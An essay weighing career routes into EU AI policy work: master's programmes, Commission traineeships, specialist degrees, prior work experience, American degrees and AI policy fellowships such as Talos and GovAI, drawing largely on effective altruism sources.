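Much of the published advice on AI policy careers in Europe comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them consider advanced AI one of the world's most pressing problems. They use the EA Forum, the movement's message board, to discuss which jobs and degrees would help them influence AI. Donors who share their concerns fund career guides and training programmes.

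These writers give details that schools and employers rarely publish, such as how many trainees stay on at the Commission. But they mostly rely on their own experience and a few conversations, and some are anonymous. They also tend to rank jobs by influence rather than by salary or security.

### Well-known schools

Langosco had no personal experience of the field and based *AI policy careers in the EU* (2019) on conversations with people in EU institutions and national governments. One of them suggested the College of Europe as a good place to build a network. Langosco also listed the London School of Economics (LSE) and Sciences Po as schools with a good reputation in Brussels.

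A former Blue Book trainee who had stayed on at the Commission wrote *EAs interested in EU policy* (2023) after talking to about 20 people. The author recommended the College of Europe, mainly for its network, to readers "still willing to do a masters". When a reader asked about alternatives, the author added LSE, Sciences Po, the Harvard Kennedy School and Blavatnik. An anonymous specialist who had advised dozens of people gave a similar list in *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb '24)*: Sciences Po, the College of Europe, or a master's at Oxford or Cambridge.

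The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they belong to a small community and read each other's posts. For example, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, refers readers interested in Europe to Langosco's 2019 post and says it has no expertise of its own on European policy careers. None of these writers mentions Hertie or UCL, perhaps because they know fewer graduates of those universities.

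The argument about networks is still plausible, because a classmate from Bruges who works at the Commission could tell an applicant about openings. According to the former trainee, the Commission never publicly advertises the great majority of its temporary jobs, so applicants need to hear about them from someone inside.

Some schools also give students direct access to employers. LSE's *Careers in Brussels* describes a recruitment fair that LSE holds in Brussels each February with Sciences Po and the College of Europe. The 22 organisations at LSE's 2026 events included the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and many public affairs consultancies, but no AI companies. Only three of the 22 offered visa sponsorship, so the fair would be much less useful to a British student without an EU passport.

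### Views from outside EA

People elsewhere in Brussels are more likely to see a master's as something everyone has. Julien Hoez, a public affairs manager, worked on British political campaigns and ran a think tank before he had one. In DeHavilland Europe's *Bursting the Bubble with Julien Hoez* (2024), he says people didn't take him seriously without a master's or a famous school on his CV, and he had to work three or four times as hard to prove himself. He saved for several years, took a degree in European politics at the University of Amsterdam, and then got a job at a European party's political foundation.

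Hoez, whose problem was money, chose a school that is not among those EA writers recommend, which suggests that some employers will accept any respectable master's. In University of Gothenburg's *Bo recommends everyone to do an internship during their studies*, a graduate who also works in Brussels public affairs says that most jobs list a master's as a requirement and the others expect more years of experience instead. Universities prefer to publish alumni who are glad they went, but *Educational Requirements for Careers in European Affairs*, from the job board EuroBrussels, also says that a master's can significantly improve an applicant's prospects.

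A master's from a well-regarded school does not guarantee a place on the European Commission's Blue Book traineeship. In Women in Foreign Policy's *How to start your EU career*, a graduate of the Institut d'études européennes in Brussels lists her school with LSE and the College of Europe as the three whose master's degrees supposedly lead straight into the EU institutions. The Commission rejected her for the traineeship but accepted her a year later. She believes a junior job in cultural affairs at a university made the difference, because the department that chose her worked on culture.

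Kristof Doms, a headhunter who recruits for companies and trade associations, also stresses subject knowledge. In Quorum's *EU Affairs Roles Are More Important Than Ever* (2022), he says many lobbyists have had to become experts in one area, such as healthcare or sustainability. He was describing an unusually strong job market, in which employers were presumably less selective than they are in a weak one.

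### Law, economics and technical degrees

Many trainees want to stay at the Commission, but few can. In an informal poll of the former trainee's cohort, more than 80% wanted to stay. The former trainee estimated that 5% to 20% of trainees do. Current and former Commission staff wrote *More EAs should consider working for the EU* (2026), and one of them guessed 10% to 20% in a reply to a reader. If those figures are typical, at least four trainees want to stay for every one who does, and perhaps as many as 16.

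According to the 2026 reply, trainees with a background in law, economics or a technical field find it easier to stay, because managers think these subjects give people "hard skills". Many other trainees have a degree in politics or policy.

Rarity may explain part of this, but not all of it, because lawyers and economists aren't rare. According to the former trainee, about 70% of trainees have studied policy, law or economics. Managers may find it easier to give a lawyer or an economist a task that others in the unit can't do.

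Specialist degrees also help with permanent jobs. The EU holds separate competitions for specialists, which usually require a particular degree and at least three years of experience, so they attract fewer applicants than the general AD5 competition. A commenter on the 2026 post estimated that people who pass the AD5 competition have about a one in three chance of being recruited from its new, longer reserve list.

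Work outside the Commission can call for similar skills. Training for Good, an EA training organisation, held a two-hour event with about ten European policymakers, some of whom said that too few campaigners could write a proposal fit to become law. People usually learn to do that in a parliament, in the civil service or through a law degree. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of evidence on hiring, points to demand for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. It expresses less confidence about policy jobs than about any other part of the field, because little recent information is public.

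Applicants can follow both the advice to choose a prestigious university and the advice to choose a specialist subject. A 2023 list of master's programmes for aspiring tech policy fellows recommended the most prestigious universities, but warned that there were already too many graduates in politics, international relations and policy. A lawyer who takes the LLM in Bruges gets both a well-known school and a specialist qualification.

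The College's value to a student also depends on their background. A computer scientist who knows nobody in Brussels could gain both contacts and an understanding of EU politics there. A politics graduate would gain the contacts but mostly study more of the same subject. For that graduate the two pieces of advice conflict, and none of these writers has evidence on whether a degree from a famous institution would make up for the lack of a specialism.

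### Working first

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, advises most undergraduates to work for one to three years before starting a policy master's. Its guide *US policy master's degrees* argues that people should find out whether they like policy work before paying for a degree in it, and that experience makes them stronger candidates for places and scholarships. The guide is about the United States, but neither argument depends on the country.

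The Commission official who described the advantage of hard skills also recommends working for one or two years before the Blue Book traineeship, because managers are more likely to keep someone with experience. Waiting much longer can make someone ineligible for the Junior Professional Programme, a two-year scheme for people already inside the Commission who have no more than about three years of experience. The programme had 25 places for around 1,000 applicants when the former trainee described it.

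One King's College London graduate took a master's in public policy, wrote a dissertation on AI policy and then joined the UK civil service. Asked on the EA Forum whether the degree had made this possible, the graduate said no, but thought it had probably led to a job one grade higher. The graduate put this down to either experience gained during the course or having plenty of time to apply for jobs instead of taking the first offer.

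Only the first of those reasons has much to do with the degree, since anyone with some savings can take longer over a job search. The graduate was still happy with the choice, having enjoyed the course and learned research methods that would have been hard to pick up alone. But the civil service will pay for an employee's master's if there is a reasonable business case, so the graduate thought it would probably have been more rational to join first and study at the employer's expense.

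Organisations that work on AI safety seem to want some experience, but not a great deal. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of such organisations described whom they wanted to hire. One to three years of general policy experience was plenty for policy roles. The leaders had trouble finding both people with policy experience and European citizens who understood AI. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, managers wanted a strong track record, which could come from years of work or a few impressive projects.

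These employers can hire whomever they like, but ministries and EU institutions have to follow formal hiring rules, and their managers may know little about the courses and projects that impress people in AI safety.

### If AI develops quickly

Some people in EA doubt that long preparation makes sense. If AI becomes far more capable within a few years, governments may make the most important decisions before today's students have any influence. After a week-long careers programme in Brussels, Joris (*What I learned from a week in the EU policy bubble*, 2025) decided that it was not worth spending 20 years (a deliberate exaggeration) working towards an influential job at the Commission. The anonymous adviser of 2024 urged people to join the AI Office as soon as it began hiring, expecting early decisions about the AI Act to shape later ones.

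80,000 Hours accepts that urgency is a good argument against a six-year American PhD. But it thinks urgency should rarely stop someone who wants to work in AI policy from doing a policy master's, which takes much less time.

That reply is more convincing for a ten-month degree in Bruges than for a two-year one in Berlin or Paris. A student who starts in September 2027 would graduate from Bruges in 2028 and from the longer courses in 2029. By 2029, people who join the AI Office in 2027 could have two years of experience enforcing the AI Act.

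Advice is divided on whether someone in a hurry should take any job at the Commission and move to AI later. Joris was advised in Brussels to "get in, then reshuffle", and thought that even a biologist might be working full-time on AI after two years. The Commission staff who wrote in 2026 are more cautious. They say that moving is fairly easy in theory, but that in practice the first unit strongly influences later jobs. Some of Langosco's contacts had also warned that people could get stuck in fisheries for years. The staff know the Commission much better than a visitor does, so it seems wise to talk to people in AI-related units before choosing where to apply.

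### American advice and American degrees

80,000 Hours has written far more about policy degrees in the United States than in Europe, and some of its advice would mislead a European reader. For example, it calls the policy master's the default degree for policy work and doesn't generally recommend a technical degree as a way into the field. If the insiders are right, though, a technical degree makes it easier to stay at the Commission.

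80,000 Hours' advice also varies with the job. According to its *AI policy in the US government*, a job that shows knowledge of AI is often worth more than a generic policy background. For policy research, its *AI policy and strategy research* puts research experience first and describes an advanced degree as useful and sometimes necessary, but very time-consuming.

80,000 Hours prefers universities in Washington because students can work in policy while they study, and the same approach seems worth following in Europe. Of the five European schools, only UCL is in London or Brussels, and it also offers its MPAs part-time.

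Europeans could also study in America. *Resources & opportunities for careers in European AI Policy* (2023) encourages them to consider it because many people could have more influence on AI policy there, and a prestigious American master's could help them get in. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* (2020) calls this path very uncertain, mainly because graduates need an employer willing to sponsor a work visa. Most federal jobs also require US citizenship.

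Tuition at the top American schools is about $31,000 to $66,000 a year before financial aid, and most degrees take two years. That is a lot to pay for someone who may have to return home afterwards, although a degree from a school like Harvard would also be well regarded in Brussels.

### Fellowships

A fellowship can provide some of what people want from a master's in much less time. The Talos Fellowship, the best-known one for EU AI policy, takes about 50 people a year. According to Talos Network, it includes eight weeks of online study, a week in Brussels meeting policymakers and, for many fellows, a paid placement of four to six months. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that hosts some of the fellows, reports in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* that Talos pays for the placements.

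The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs three-month fellowships in London. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for people who want to do something other than research, such as communications or policy engagement. It has no formal requirements, and AISI proposed some of the projects in an earlier round. Applications for the 2027 round closed in July 2026.

| Option | Length | Cost or pay | Published outcomes |
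|---|---|---|---|
| Talos Fellowship | 8 weeks online, 1 week in Brussels, often a placement of 4–6 months | Placement is paid | 58 of 83 alumni in AI policy or safety |
| GovAI Applied Track | 3 months | Pays £12,000 | Examples of employers, no percentages |
| College of Europe | 10 months | €30,000 with room and most meals | Sectors for one programme, no AI figure |
| Blavatnik MPP | 12 months | £54,650 before scholarships | No AI figure |

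The Talos figure comes from a fundraising post by Talos Network and covers 2022 to 2025. It is more relevant than anything the five schools publish because it counts jobs in AI policy and safety. But it is subject to selection effects too, since many fellows already have a master's or PhD when they arrive. A commenter also asked whether fellows achieve more than the people employers would otherwise have hired.

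Talos also cites the 80,000 Hours survey as independent evidence that it is the second-best source of AI policy talent in the world. The survey shows only that Talos came second, after BlueDot's courses, in a list of programmes that the 38 leaders suggested for gaining skills. It may not be fully independent either, since the foundation Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and has provided most of Talos's budget. The leaders' good opinion of Talos still matters because some of them may be hiring its fellows.

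The main problem with fellowships is that they are hard to get. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy. Many technical research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and the author thinks the policy ones are similarly demanding. By comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates that the top American policy schools accept 15% to 50% of applicants. People accepted to the Talos fellowship may still not get a placement, and without one the fellowship is more like a short course than a job.

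A fellowship doesn't satisfy an employer who requires a master's. It may suit people who already have a degree and some experience but know little about AI policy. Talos has started a separate programme for people with at least ten years of experience. The EA *Opportunities Board* lists it at €5,000 a month, with a deadline of 6 December 2026.

Talos took applications for its spring 2026 fellowship round in September and October 2025 and picked its fellows in December. On a similar timetable, a recent graduate could apply for both a fellowship and a master's in the same autumn and take up the master's only if they didn't get the fellowship.
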